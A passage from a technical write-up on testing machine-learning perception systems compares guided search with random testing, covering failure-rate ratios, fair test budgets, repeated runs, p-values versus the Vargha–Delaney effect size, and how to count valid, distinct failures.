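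| Clothing classifier | 8.2% | 28% | 3.4 |
| Valet parking, loosest definition | 4.5% | 21% | 4.8 |
| Parallel-gripper robot (MARTENS) | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.3 |
| Car interior, score of 0.8 or less (ISU-Test on Gemini-2.5-Flash) | 1.5% | 15% | 10 |
| Valet parking, strictest definition | 0.5% | 5.6% | 11 |
| Digit classifier | 0.3% | 30% | 90 |

The ratio rises as failures become rarer, except on the parallel-gripper robot. Guidance hardly helped there, because the search scored only the detector's error and most of the robot's failures had other causes.

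The ratios compare total failures rather than distinct failures, and the ratios for the two classifiers are too high if the search generated images that aren't included in the count. Only the robots used an ordinary object detector. PROBE also beat random search, but the table omits its failure rates because they cover only the patches that PROBE returned.

### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison gives guided search and random testing the same budget, measured in either tests or time. Counting tests is reasonable when a slow simulator takes up nearly all the time. When images are quick to produce, equal time is fairer, as the digit classifier shows. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) reports a similar result for ordinary software, where making a systematic method more effective also makes it slower, and random testing becomes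 more efficient for programs above a certain size.

The budget for guided search should include preparation. Sorokin and colleagues ran preliminary experiments to choose good settings for their search algorithms, and the surrogate models of Ben Abdessalem and colleagues needed about 33 hours of simulation before the search began. Random testing needs neither. Both methods should also keep the failures they find in the same way. In the key-point study, this would have meant giving random search an archive.

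Since both methods depend on chance, a single run of each proves little. Researchers usually repeat each method 10 to 30 times and use a statistical test to see whether the difference could be accidental. A small *p*-value doesn't mean that the difference is large, so they also report an effect size. A common one is the Vargha–Delaney measure:

*A* = (pairs in which method 1 does better + half of the ties) / (all pairs of one result from each method).

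A value of 0.5 means no difference, and a value of 1 means that the first method always does better. Ten runs of each method make 100 pairs. If the guided search wins 70 of them and ties 10, *A* is 0.75.

PROBE's results show why the *p*-value and the effect size both matter. On the detector trained with fixtures, failing patches from PROBE were on average a quarter as large as those from random search, with a *p*-value below 0.001. But Isaku and colleagues report an effect size of only 0.59, which means that a randomly chosen failing patch from PROBE is smaller than one from random search 59% of the time. With thousands of patches, even a slight difference gives a tiny *p*-value. Patches from the same run also descend from one another, so they are not independent observations.

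Failures should count only if they are valid and distinct. To check validity, people can review a random sample of images from each method without knowing which method produced them. To keep failures distinct, Byun and colleagues skipped any failure whose latent vector lay too close to that of an earlier one with the same label. A tester with a simulator could do the same with scene parameters, or group similar failures and count the groups. The number of failures counted depends on the similarity limit, so the tester should choose it before seeing the results.

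A search also tends to select scenes that scored badly by luck. If a simulator or generator draws a scene slightly differently each time, the worst score among thousands will usually be worse than that scene's average. Testers can correct for this by generating each failing scene again with new random seeds and counting only failures that recur.

Uniform random sampling is a weak baseline for judging a guided search. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026), a study of neural networks on simulated wave-based hardware, also tested random "corners", where every parameter is at one end of its range. With the same 16,256 evaluations as the search, random corners came within 10% of the error the search found for 8 of the 24 networks.

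For a detector, a comparable baseline would combine the thickest fog, the greatest distance, the darkest clothes and the lowest sun, as long as the pedestrian is still visible. In Wan and Wang's results on questions about pictures, the strongest changes revealed more affected questions than a covering array did, which suggests that this baseline could be hard to beat. If it finds as many distinct failures as a genetic algorithm, a tester who knows which end of each range is harder doesn't need the algorithm.
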